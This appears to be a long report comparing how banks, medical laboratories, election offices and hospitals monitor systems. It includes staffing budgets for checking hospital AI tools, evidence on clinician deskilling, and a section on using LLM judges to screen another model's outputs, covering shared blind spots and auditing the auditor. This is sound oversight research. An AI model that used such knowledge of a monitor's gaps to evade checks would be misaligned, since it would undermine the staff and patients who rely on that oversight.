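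One good argument for loosening the rules is that a small bank with one simple credit model might gain little from a long annual report on it. But the models that banks have used without trouble for years are the easiest to review less often, and a bank's own managers now have more say over how often to review them.

The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because these were "novel and rapidly evolving". In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. Under the framework, examiners ask who monitors a system and who is accountable for it, and they look for stronger controls where a failure could do more harm. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC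 Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Neither regulatory document obliges a bank to appoint someone to monitor its AI agents.

#### Does the challenge work?

Banks rarely publish what their reviewers find, so there is little public evidence on how often independent reviewers catch a bad model. The best-known failure happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its investment office. That January, the office had begun using a new model of how much its trades could lose on a bad day, and the estimate fell by about half. The bank's own inquiry found that the reviewers had approved the model under pressure to work quickly and may have overlooked flaws as a result. Staff were copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and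 one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

The model made the losing trades appear to stay within the bank's limits, though it did not cause them. The bank already had an independent review group with the skill to find such errors, but the group seems to have lacked enough influence to make the traders wait. One notorious failure can't show how well the approach works in general, and the model was new, so the case is better evidence about independence than about monitoring trusted systems.

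Models of trading losses are easier to check than most credit models, because the bank learns every evening how much it lost. A 1996 rule from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, uses these daily results to test the models. A loss should exceed the model's estimate on only one trading day in 100, or 2.5 days in a 250-day year. Nothing happens if there are up to four such days, but from five the bank may have to hold more capital, and ten or more create a presumption that the model is wrong.

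Even this is a fairly weak test. An accurate model will have at least five bad days in about 11% of years, and a model whose estimates are exceeded twice as often as they should be will have four or fewer in about 44%. A loan model is harder to check because a borrower may take a year or more to default, and a rejected applicant has no loan to default on.

### Control samples in medical laboratories

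A hospital's chemistry analyser may measure sodium, potassium and glucose in hundreds of blood samples a day, and its errors are rarely large enough to matter. The laboratory technologist on duty still checks it every day by running control samples, which are manufactured fluids with known concentrations, and comparing the results with the expected values.

US federal rules generally require a laboratory to run at least two controls, at different concentrations, each day it tests patients, although it can justify a different plan based on its own risks. If the controls fail, the laboratory can't report patients' results for that test until someone fixes the problem. Staff must also review patients' results since the last good control. Laboratories must verify the analyser's calibration at least every six months, and after major maintenance or certain changes of reagent (the chemicals the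 test uses).

#### A control rule with numbers

A control result varies slightly from day to day even when the analyser is working perfectly. Laboratories measure this normal variation as a standard deviation (SD) and must decide how far a result can stray before they act.

Suppose a laboratory runs two sodium controls each day, one at 120 and one at 140 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), each with an SD of 1. One simple rule is to stop if either control is more than 2 SD from its expected value. A correct result strays that far about 4.6% of the time, so with two controls the chance of a false alarm is

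1 − (1 − 0.046)² ≈ 9%

or about one day in 11. That may not sound bad for one test. But on an analyser that runs 20 tests under the same rule, at least one would give a false alarm on about 84% of days, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

In 1981, the chemist James Westgard and colleagues proposed combining several rules to reduce false alarms without missing too many real faults. One combination stops testing if either control is more than 3 SD out, or if both are more than 2 SD out in the same direction. Here is how often each rule would stop testing on a given day, first with a good analyser and then with one that has begun to read 2 mmol/L too high:

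| Rule | Good analyser | Reading 2 mmol/L too high |
|---|---|---|
| Either control more than 2 SD out | 9% | 75% |
| Either control more than 3 SD out | 0.5% | 29% |
| Either more than 3 SD out, or both more than 2 SD out in the same direction | 0.6% | 41% |

For example, if the controls read 122.3 and 142.4, neither is off by 3 SD, but both are more than 2 SD too high. One such result could easily be chance, but two on the same day would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 days, so the technologist should stop.

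The combined rule finds the fault much more often than the 3 SD rule alone and adds hardly any false alarms. With 20 tests, the share of days with at least one false alarm falls from 84% to about 12%. But the laboratory takes about two and a half days on average to find the fault. If it tests 500 patients a day and the fault starts just after a daily check, about 1,200 people will get a sodium result that is slightly too high. An error of 2 mmol/L would rarely change anyone's treatment, and a bigger error would show up sooner. One of 4 mmol/L would trigger the combined rule on about 99% of days.

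#### Who checks the laboratory?

The technologist who runs the controls usually also runs the analyser, so the daily check isn't independent. Independence matters less here than in a cockpit or a bank, because the control's expected value is known beforehand and the rule leaves little room for interpretation. Staff can still cheat by repeating a failed control until it passes, which Westgard has long criticised in laboratories that use the 2 SD rule.

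Outside organisations provide a more independent check, called proficiency testing. For many tests in the US, they send each laboratory five samples three times a year without revealing the correct values, and the laboratory usually has to get at least four right. If a laboratory fails repeatedly, regulators can stop it from offering the test. Laboratories have to test these samples as they would a patient's, but staff generally know which ones they are and may take extra care with them.

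Daily controls are good at finding a faulty analyser, but they can't detect a sample with the wrong patient's name on it. In 2007, Paolo Carraro and Mario Plebani reported on 160 confirmed errors in an Italian hospital's urgent-testing laboratory. Only 15% arose during analysis, while 62% arose earlier, for example when staff collected or labelled the sample. The controls may partly explain the low share for analysis, but a laboratory with perfect control charts could still send out many wrong results.

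#### Software that releases results

Many laboratories let software release routine results without anyone looking at them, which they call autoverification. The software applies rules that the laboratory has written. It might release a potassium result only if

- the result is between 3.0 and 6.0 mmol/L,
- it differs by less than 1.0 from the patient's previous result,
- the analyser has raised no warning about the sample, and
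- the latest controls passed.

When a medical laboratory uses software rules to release test results automatically, any result that doesn't meet the rules goes to a technologist. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has required them to test these rules before use, at least once a year, and after any change that could affect the rules.

Staff can test the software without real patients by entering made-up results and seeing what it does. With the rules above, it should release a potassium of 5.9 if the previous result was 5.5, but hold it if the previous result was 4.2. It should also hold a 6.1, and a normal 4.5 on a day when the controls failed. If an update has removed one of the rules, the matching case will show it immediately. Nobody had run a comparable test on Britain's flight-planning software after its supplier's rewrite removed a check.

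These periodic tests show that the software follows its rules, but they can't show whether the rules are any good. A sample contaminated by fluid from a patient's drip may produce a believable but wrong potassium result, which the software will release because it meets the laboratory's rules.

### Auditing an election that nobody disputes

Most American voters mark a paper ballot or use a machine that prints one, and then a scanner counts it. The scanners are very accurate, but a faulty setting or malicious software could change many votes without any visible sign. In a risk-limiting audit, election officials check a random sample of the paper ballots by hand after the scanners finish counting. The statistician Philip Stark published the first such method in 2008, and Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017.

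Many states audit the count in one or a few contests per election, because checking every contest would be too much work. Neither the decision to audit nor the choice of contest depends on a complaint or a suspicion that the count was wrong. County officials usually do the work, often in pairs from different parties, and members of the public can watch. In Colorado, officials choose the ballots by rolling ten-sided dice in public after the counties have submitted their results, so nobody who wanted to alter the count could know in advance which ballots would be checked.

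#### When to stop

Officials first choose a risk limit, the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner. They then draw ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand, so the sample size isn't fixed in advance.

In the simplest version, they look only at the paper. Suppose the scanners reported a two-candidate result of 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%:

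1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For every sampled ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply the score by 1.1, which is 55% divided by 50%.
3. For every ballot that shows a vote for the reported loser, multiply it by 0.9, which is 45% divided by 50%.
4. Stop and confirm the winner when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

If the contest was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so on average it does not grow:

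0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1

A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner really lost, the chance is even lower. The 1 in 20 limit holds however many ballots the officials draw, so they can check the score after each one and stop as soon as it is high enough.

If the reported result is right, the audit needs about 600 ballots on average. That number is nearly the same whether 20,000 or 2 million people voted, but it depends heavily on the margin, rising to about 15,000 at 51% to 49%.

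Officials need far fewer ballots if the scanners keep a separate record of how they read each one. They can then compare each sampled ballot with its own record. Misreading one candidate's vote as the other's changes the margin by two votes, so for a ten-point lead to be false, the scanners must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that 59 random ballots would include none of those is

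0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 5% is 60. Election offices use methods that need slightly more ballots, partly so that a single mismatch doesn't force a full hand count.

#### Georgia in 2020

Georgia held its first statewide audit of this kind after the November 2020 presidential election, in which Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of some 5 million. With a margin of less than 0.3 points, the paper-only method at a 5% risk limit would have required officials to pull an average of roughly 750,000 ballots at random from storage in 159 counties. They decided it would be easier to count all the ballots by hand.

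The hand count confirmed that Biden had won. It also found nearly 6,000 ballots in four counties that were missing from the first results because local officials had not scanned them or had not uploaded the totals. Biden's lead was 12,284 in the hand count and 12,670 in the corrected machine count, which Georgia certified. People make mistakes when they count 5 million paper ballots, so the 386-vote difference isn't evidence that the scanners were wrong.

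Nobody had been looking for those missing ballots, and a test of the scanners alone would not have found them. But Georgia's audit also had a weakness. Most voters had made their choices on a touchscreen that printed the ballot. Stark has argued that the count didn't qualify as a risk-limiting audit, because nobody had established that the printed ballots matched what the voters chose.

Only voters can check whether a machine-printed ballot matches their choices, and few do it well. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers reported in 2020, the machines deliberately changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without special prompting, only 40% of voters looked over the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. The audit is a very good check on counting when voters mark the paper by hand, but when a machine prints the ballots, it depends on millions of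 people checking a device that almost always works.

### What hospitals and AI companies could copy

| | Autopilot and pilot flying | Bank model | Laboratory analyser | Ballot scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Pilot monitoring | Business analysts, then independent reviewers and auditors | Technologist on duty, plus an outside tester | Election officials, with the public watching |
| What starts a check | Every flight, with calls at set points | The bank's schedule, or a change | Every day of testing, or a change | The end of an election |
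| Independence | Low, and often junior | Separate managers, same employer | Low each day, high for outside tests | Moderate, because the choice of ballots is random and public |
| What the checker can stop | Sometimes the approach, otherwise can only object | Use of the model, if managers agree | Patients' results for that test | Confirmation of the winner, until a full hand count |
| Does it work? | Partly, as crews miss many slips | Uncertain | Well for the analyser, not for mislabelled samples | Well for the count, if the paper is right |

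All four industries assign the checking to a specific role, and the person in that role doesn't need a reason to start. This probably makes checking easier, since nobody has to justify spending time on a system that seems fine. Any hospital or company could do the same, whatever kind of system it uses.

The four also decide before the check what should happen after a bad result, though banks and airlines do so less precisely. A laboratory stops the test if two controls are more than 2 SD too high, and an election office ends the audit at a score set in advance. Cockpit decisions are often less clear, but airlines set limits on speed and rate of descent at fixed heights during an approach, and an aircraft outside those limits should go around. A first officer can then cite a limit instead of a feeling that the captain is wrong, but the limits don't guarantee that anyone will speak up. Berman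 saw 11 approaches that broke such limits without the required calls, and eight were still outside them at the last checkpoint.

Checkers seem to need more independence when the correct answer is less clear. Technologists can check their own analysers by testing a sample whose concentration is printed on the bottle. Nobody can look up whether a captain should abandon a landing or whether a credit model's assumptions are still reasonable, and a junior colleague will find it hard to win an argument about either with someone senior. A hospital that relies on judgement to check its AI tools should therefore worry more about who employs the reviewer and whether a senior doctor can overrule them.

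Laboratories and election offices can also easily get correct answers to check their systems against. A control sample costs little, and an election leaves a complete paper record. A hospital can do something similar for a tool that reads scans or summarises records, because an expert can often establish the right answer in minutes. It can't do this for a tool that predicts death within 180 days. Re-running stored patient records through such a tool would show that the software still works, but not whether the patients had changed. Penn's algorithm would presumably have passed that test every day during the pandemic.

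Control charts also need a system that changes slowly. A laboratory typically collects about 20 results to learn a control sample's normal variation, and it has to check again when it changes the reagent. An AI product that its developer updates weekly might never have a stable baseline. Banks' annual reviews have the same limitation, which helps explain why regulators treated generative AI separately.

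Election audits check the result rather than the machine, so they would work just as well if someone had replaced the scanner's software the night before, provided that the paper ballots were trustworthy. A company could audit an AI system's decisions in the same way, by drawing a random sample after each month ends and comparing it with answers that people reached independently. It would learn how reliable that month's decisions were even if the developer had changed the model during the month.

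## What staff does monitoring need, and where do they come from?

A computer can draw a random sample of an AI system's decisions in seconds, but people have to read the cases, work out whether anything has changed, and get problems fixed. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, mostly based in the United States, about how hospitals handle this work. The study found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI tools, even at large academic centres. One interviewee had worked in an IT department where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

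### Four kinds of work

Monitoring a tool involves four tasks, which need different people:

| Task | Who can do it | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the tool's inputs, its outputs and later outcomes | A data engineer who knows the hospital's records | Nearly all of it, until the records system changes |
| Judging sampled cases | A clinician who could do the task without the tool | A first screening |
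| Interpreting changes | A statistician or data scientist, with a clinician | The calculations and alerts |
| Deciding and following up | A manager or senior clinician with authority over the tool | Reminders and record-keeping |

Interpreting a change usually takes two people. A statistician can calculate that a fall in referrals is too large to be chance, but a nurse may know that the ward stopped admitting the sickest patients that month. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees said that predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays, so the team sets thresholds that allow for the drift.

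IHI, a non-profit that works on health care quality, describes hospitals that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Duke Health in North Carolina names a clinical owner and a model owner for each tool (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). If someone reports a safety event and marks it as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a central monitor from Duke's AI governance team join the investigation. Joyce and colleagues add that a tool bought from a vendor still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and that the hospital has to reassign the duty when that person changes jobs.

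Most of these people already work for the hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, a radiology team has put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors them, and its 24 authors come from radiology, IT and digital health. The author list doesn't show how many staff the monitoring takes, but few community hospitals could assemble a similar group. Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues found it difficult both to hire qualified experts and to train existing staff.

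Hospitals might also copy the way they supervise drugs. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* proposes a chief health AI officer to oversee all of a hospital's tools, and compares the support doctors need on the wards to the work of clinical pharmacists. A pharmacist knows enough about drugs and patients to notice a bad prescription, without making the drugs or treating the patients. Training some nurses or pharmacists to check AI tools in the same way may be easier than recruiting data scientists who understand medicine.

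### What hospitals report spending

Published accounts of monitoring describe staff roles much more often than hours or money. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI. Only 28% of those evaluations reported the cost of introducing the system, and 57% reported the cost of running it. Wang and Wang's own review of 12 hospital deployments found good evidence of who did the work after launch but very little about what that work cost.

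One of the few figures on staff time comes from Stanford, where auditing two models took 115 hours, an average of 57.5 hours each. In a KFF Health News story in Scientific American, Nigam Shah of Stanford questioned whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could properly validate an AI algorithm as used in its own clinical care.

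Nurses in Los Angeles County spent about seven minutes per dose reviewing videos to make sure that an AI system was correctly confirming that tuberculosis patients had taken their medicine. According to the model in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence monitoring for active tuberculosis treatment*, even with these reviews the system would save about $1,500 per patient compared with having a health worker watch every dose. Without them it would save about $700 more, so checking every dose would use up roughly a third of the savings.

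The time an AI tool saves doesn't automatically pay for monitoring it. Wang and Wang describe a tool for nurses' handover notes in three Taiwanese hospitals that cost about $1,900 to $2,500 a month to run and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of work. But those hours were spread in small amounts across many nurses, so unless the hospitals cut overtime or changed their staffing, they had no extra money to hire a reviewer.

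### A worked budget

Suppose a hospital uses 20 AI tools. The time its reviewers need each month is

hours = tools × cases per tool × minutes per case / 60

Three of the assumptions below come from real hospitals or clinics, though none of those institutions did exactly this work. The seven minutes per case is the Los Angeles figure, and the 57.5 hours per audit is Stanford's. The split between 10 higher-risk and 10 lower-risk tools follows *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, which reports that one health system rated about half its AI tools low-risk after a quick set of questions. The other figures are invented.

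| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 2 hours per tool | 40 |
| Judging cases | 100 cases per higher-risk tool and 20 per lower-risk tool, at 7 minutes each | 140 |
| Interpreting changes | 3 hours per higher-risk tool, 1 hour per lower-risk tool | 40 |
| Deciding and following up | 2 hours per higher-risk tool, half an hour per lower-risk tool | 25 |
| Auditing | 57.5 hours a year per higher-risk tool | 48 |
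| **Total** | | **293** |

If a full-time employee works 140 hours a month after holidays and sick leave, the hospital needs about two full-time posts. At an assumed $100 an hour, including benefits, they would cost about $350,000 a year.

The number of posts depends most on the minutes spent on each case. At two minutes, roughly the time Stanford's staff needed to read a chart for the hospice screen, the hospital would need about 1.4 posts. At 20 minutes, which is plausible for a complicated patient, it would need nearly four.

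For a higher-risk tool, a month of checks that found no failures would rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a year of them would rule out rates above 0.25% if nothing changed and the reviewers missed nothing. Getting stronger evidence for every tool will require a much larger budget.

The budget also leaves out repairs, which a monitoring team needs some spare time to make. At UW Health in Wisconsin, doctors use software that drafts notes from recorded visits. Wang and Wang report that after a change to a template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring process, which included a weekly review, caught the fall. Staff then had to redesign the template, train users and change how new users started. Employees of the software's vendor helped write the original account, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues' *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*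 (2025), so it may describe the product more favorably than an outsider would.

### Why small hospitals pay more

The number of cases a reviewer needs to read depends on how precise the answer has to be, and hardly at all on the size of the hospital. A hospital with a tenth of the patients therefore has to read nearly as many cases per tool to get an equally precise answer. If both used the same 20 tools, the $350,000 would be about $9 per admission at a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year and about $88 at one with 4,000. Small hospitals probably use fewer tools, which narrows the gap, but the difference in cost may help explain why independent American hospitals monitor less than those in larger groups.

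Small hospitals also have trouble hiring experts part-time. The budget includes about 40 hours of statistical work a month, less than a third of a full-time post, and few statisticians want a job with so few hours in a small town. Joyce and colleagues advise keeping the people who oversee a tool separate from those who run it, which is difficult if two employees do all the IT work.

The March 2026 report also describes Bryan Health, a Nebraska hospital group that reviews proposed AI tools through five specialist subgroups, each with its own 12 questions. At the time, the group was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch. A committee can review a new tool in a few meetings, but monitoring takes hours every month for as long as the tool is in use.

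Large organisations have a different problem, because the people who need monitoring results may work in many buildings and departments. Vanderbilt University's *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025) describes a dashboard with short summaries that users can expand and a separate page for each model. Its designers still found it hard to support teams spread across the health system.

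### Sharing the work

The cheapest option for a small hospital is to let the vendor monitor the product. The vendor can compare many customers but usually doesn't know what happened to their patients, and it has an obvious interest in finding no problems. Vendor monitoring therefore seems adequate for finding outages and data errors, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether the tool still helps patients. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to point out any version change that could affect safety.

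A regional service would be more independent. Suppose ten small hospitals use the same 20 tools and records system. A shared team could extract the data, interpret the changes and do the audits once for all of them, and each hospital could judge a tenth of the cases. Each hospital's share of the work would fall from 293 hours a month to about 52, and nearly half of that time would go to its own decisions and follow-up. This is a best case, since real hospitals differ in their software and patients.

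Sharing the cases also gives each hospital weaker evidence about itself. Ten hospitals that each read ten cases a month for a higher-risk tool would together read 100. If all 100 were correct, the failure rate across the group would probably be below 3%. But ten correct cases at one hospital rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The group would notice a bad software update quickly, but might take many months to notice that one hospital's new scanner was causing the tool to make errors.

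Wang and Wang consider regional sharing a reasonable option if financing, data access and accountability are settled first, but they warn that it can move work to a regional body whose capacity nobody has measured. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes a shared service for radiology in which patient data can stay at each hospital, but its developers have tested it only in simulation.

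Professional registries are further along, at least in radiology. The American College of Radiology automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals, tells each hospital how its tools are performing, and can spot trends sooner than any single hospital could. Radiology suits this because a radiologist writes a report on nearly every scan anyway. Comparing the AI's results with those reports was fairly common in the interviews in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. This takes little extra work, but if the radiologist saw the AI's result first, the report isn't an independent check. A registry for predictions of death or sepsis would have no such reports.

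A small hospital could reasonably have the vendor watch for technical faults and a registry or regional team look for problems with the product. One local person would read a few cases and have the power to stop the tool, a job that is difficult to outsource.

### Monitoring one model across many uses

A hospital may use one large language model for dozens of purposes, such as summarising hospital stays, drafting notes and writing discharge instructions. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes capability-based monitoring, which means monitoring the model's capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of monitoring each use separately.

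Its main advantage is that weak signals add up. Suppose three tools normally leave something important out of 2% of their summaries, and reviewers read 100 summaries from each tool every month. If a fault raises the rate to 5% for all three, reviewers will find about five omissions per tool. A reviewer looking at one tool might dismiss them, because five or more would occur by chance in about 5% of normal months. Across the three tools, reviewers will find about 15, and that many or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 months. In Kellogg and colleagues' own hypothetical example, the combined results show that the model leaves things out when a patient's record is too long, and one change to how the hospital prepares the records fixes all three tools.

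The approach could also save a lot of reading time. If staff read 100 cases a month for each of 20 uses, at seven minutes a case, they need about 233 hours a month. If those uses depend on four capabilities, reading 100 cases for each capability takes about 47 hours. However, each use would then contribute only about 20 cases a month, so a fault in just one use could easily go unnoticed in the average. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses still need their own monitoring, and that one repair may not work everywhere.

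They haven't yet reported results from a hospital that uses the method. The method also doesn't suit single-purpose algorithms such as Penn's mortality model, which has only one capability to check. For small organisations, they suggest a "lite" version in which staff maintain basic safety controls and read a simple sample of summaries. That seems realistic for a hospital that could spare one person for a day or two a month.

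### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Staff who judge cases need to be able to do the work without the AI, but they may get less practice once the AI is in use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Doctors there measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced AI that points out growths. In both periods, the colonoscopies they compared were done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors. According to the summary in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

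The researchers did not assign the doctors or the periods at random, and they had no comparison group that never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow or disappear.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

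| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors had up to two years of additional practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors hadn't found more growths with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

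Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss may therefore be temporary. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The corresponding figure for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Although the two studies counted different things, both results are consistent with a modest loss, to about 0.8 times the earlier odds.

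Most monitors are in a situation closer to the Polish one, because they judge sampled cases unaided but use the AI in the rest of their work. If a reviewer's detection rate fell by a fifth, from 70% of faults to 56%, a reviewer checking 2% of outputs would catch the first fault at about the 90th faulty output, on average, instead of the 71st. That decline would be worth preventing, but the checks would still be useful.

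Hospitals would struggle to notice such a loss in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies from each period. A doctor who does 300 a year would take nearly three years to do that many. Combining several doctors' results, or testing doctors on stored cases with known answers, would be much faster.

Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals require staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI, in simulations if necessary. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar proposal, comparing it to requiring pilots to fly sometimes without the autopilot. It also asks how long a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would keep noticing missing clauses. The argument is plausible, but neither proposal includes evidence on how much practice is enough.

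Requiring doctors to sometimes practise without the AI might also lead to a few missed growths, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in more patients with the AI than before they had it. Practising on stored videos avoids that problem, but it doesn't train doctors' manual skills.

Blind review of sampled cases could serve as practice at no additional cost. The hospital in the budget reviews 1,200 cases a month. If it divided them among 20 clinicians who didn't see the AI's answers, each would spend seven hours a month judging 60 cases. Twenty reviewers will be less consistent than one or two, so the hospital should occasionally give several of them the same case.

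### Using AI to check AI

Judging cases takes nearly half of the budgeted hours, so hospitals have good reason to automate it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend having a separate language model, often called an LLM judge, screen the outputs and having people review those it flags.

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts 10,000 notes a month, and 1% of them contain a serious error. At seven minutes each, reading every note would take 1,167 hours a month, or more than eight full-time posts. (The seven minutes is a real figure, but the other numbers are invented.) If the judge catches 80% of the bad notes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it will flag 575 notes, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. People can read those in 67 hours. A random sample of 575 notes would contain only about six bad ones.

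AI can also be more reliable than a tired person. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers caught. But an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Kellogg and colleagues note that many language models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so a weakness in one is a reason to test related models.

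Suppose 40 of the hospital's 100 bad notes come from a weakness that the judge shares, and the judge catches only 20% of those but 80% of the rest. It would catch 56 bad notes instead of 80. The hospital might not notice, because the judge could still catch 80% of the errors that staff made up to test it. A judge from a different developer would probably share fewer weaknesses, though the comparison models for brain scans tended to fail on the same difficult images despite their different designs. Staff should also test the judge on real errors found in other ways, such as through complaints.

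Someone has to keep checking the judge. Kellogg and colleagues call this auditing the auditor, and recommend that people regularly compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Reviewers who read only the notes it flags will find its false alarms but not its misses, so they also need to read a random sample of the notes it passed. In the original example, where the judge catches 80% of the errors, about one in 471 of the passed notes contains an error, so reviewers would need about 55 hours to find one. Reviewers also have to repeat the comparison when a developer updates either model, because a change in the number of flags could then come from the judge.

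Shah asked how many more people a hospital would need if it used one model to monitor another. In this example, reading the flagged notes and looking for one missed error would together take about 122 hours a month, a little less than one full-time post. The hospital would also have to pay for computing and for someone to maintain the monitoring model. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this may be too expensive for organisations with few resources.

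## What would make an organisation keep paying for checks that rarely find anything?

A hospital that spends $350,000 a year checking its AI tools will find nothing serious in most years, and it could stop paying for the checks each time it sets a new budget. Rao and colleagues list five groups of problems that hamper every kind of AI monitoring: organisational incentives and culture, scarce resources, poor visibility, a lack of trusted methods, and the pace of change. Their workshops show that practitioners worry about incentives, but not how much organisations have cut monitoring because of them. Other fields have better evidence on that.

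### Why monitoring loses support

Monitoring can look like a waste of money even when it works. If a serious fault starts in one year out of ten, the chance of five years without one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so most hospitals would pay for five years of checks without finding a serious fault. Ten years of checking would cost $3.5 million. That is a good investment if it prevents $5 million of harm when the fault arrives, but in the other nine years the accounts would show only the cost.

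Voters seem to judge prevention in much the same way. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A hospital's managers may judge prevention better, because they know more about their own tools than voters know about flood defences.

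Finding a fault creates work and blame. Someone has to repair the tool, trace the affected patients and explain why nobody noticed sooner. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. Colleagues would usually react more mildly to an honest software fault, but an analyst who expects even some resentment may treat a borderline figure as acceptable.

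Much of the benefit of checking goes to people who don't pay for it. If 50 similar hospitals use one product, a hospital that finds a fault gets about a fiftieth of the benefit. A hospital that counts only its own patients would, by the earlier square-root rule for sampling, check about a seventh as often as would be best for all 50. The other 49 may not hear about the fault. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles.

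Each hospital may also wait for another to check. This can happen without any of the social loafing seen in experiments, because waiting can be a sensible gamble. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any of n hospitals could do a check at cost c, and each suffers a loss h if nobody does. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, each skips the check with probability

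(c/h)^(1/(n − 1))

and the chance that nobody does it is (c/h)^(n/(n − 1)). If the check costs a tenth of the loss, each of two hospitals will skip it 10% of the time, and both will skip it 1% of the time. With ten hospitals, each skips it 77% of the time, and nobody does it about 8% of the time. So the extra eight hospitals make the check less likely to happen, and assigning it to one of them would solve the problem.

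Managers can try to fix these problems by measuring the monitors' work, but the monitors may then focus on meeting the measure instead of finding faults. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs looked at 226 patients at its Phoenix hospital. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors found an average of 115. Reported waiting times had counted towards staff bonuses and pay rises. A reviewer who has to complete 100 cases a month could likewise meet the target by choosing the shortest records.

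### How the Post Office ended a review

Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, shows what can happen when an organisation has strong reasons not to find a fault. The British Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. The Post Office usually held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for any shortfall Horizon showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

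In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to look into subpostmasters' complaints. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had not yet found system-wide problems, but it described defects that had affected 76 branches.

That month, on the advice of a barrister, Simon Clarke, the Post Office also started a weekly call to gather reports of Horizon problems from across the organisation. This routine monitoring began some 14 years late. In August Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of an earlier call, and warned the Post Office of its legal duty to keep such records.

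In March 2015 the Post Office ended Second Sight's engagement, shortly before the firm was due to finish its second report. The Post Office maintained that nobody had found a systemic fault. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions with a single Act.

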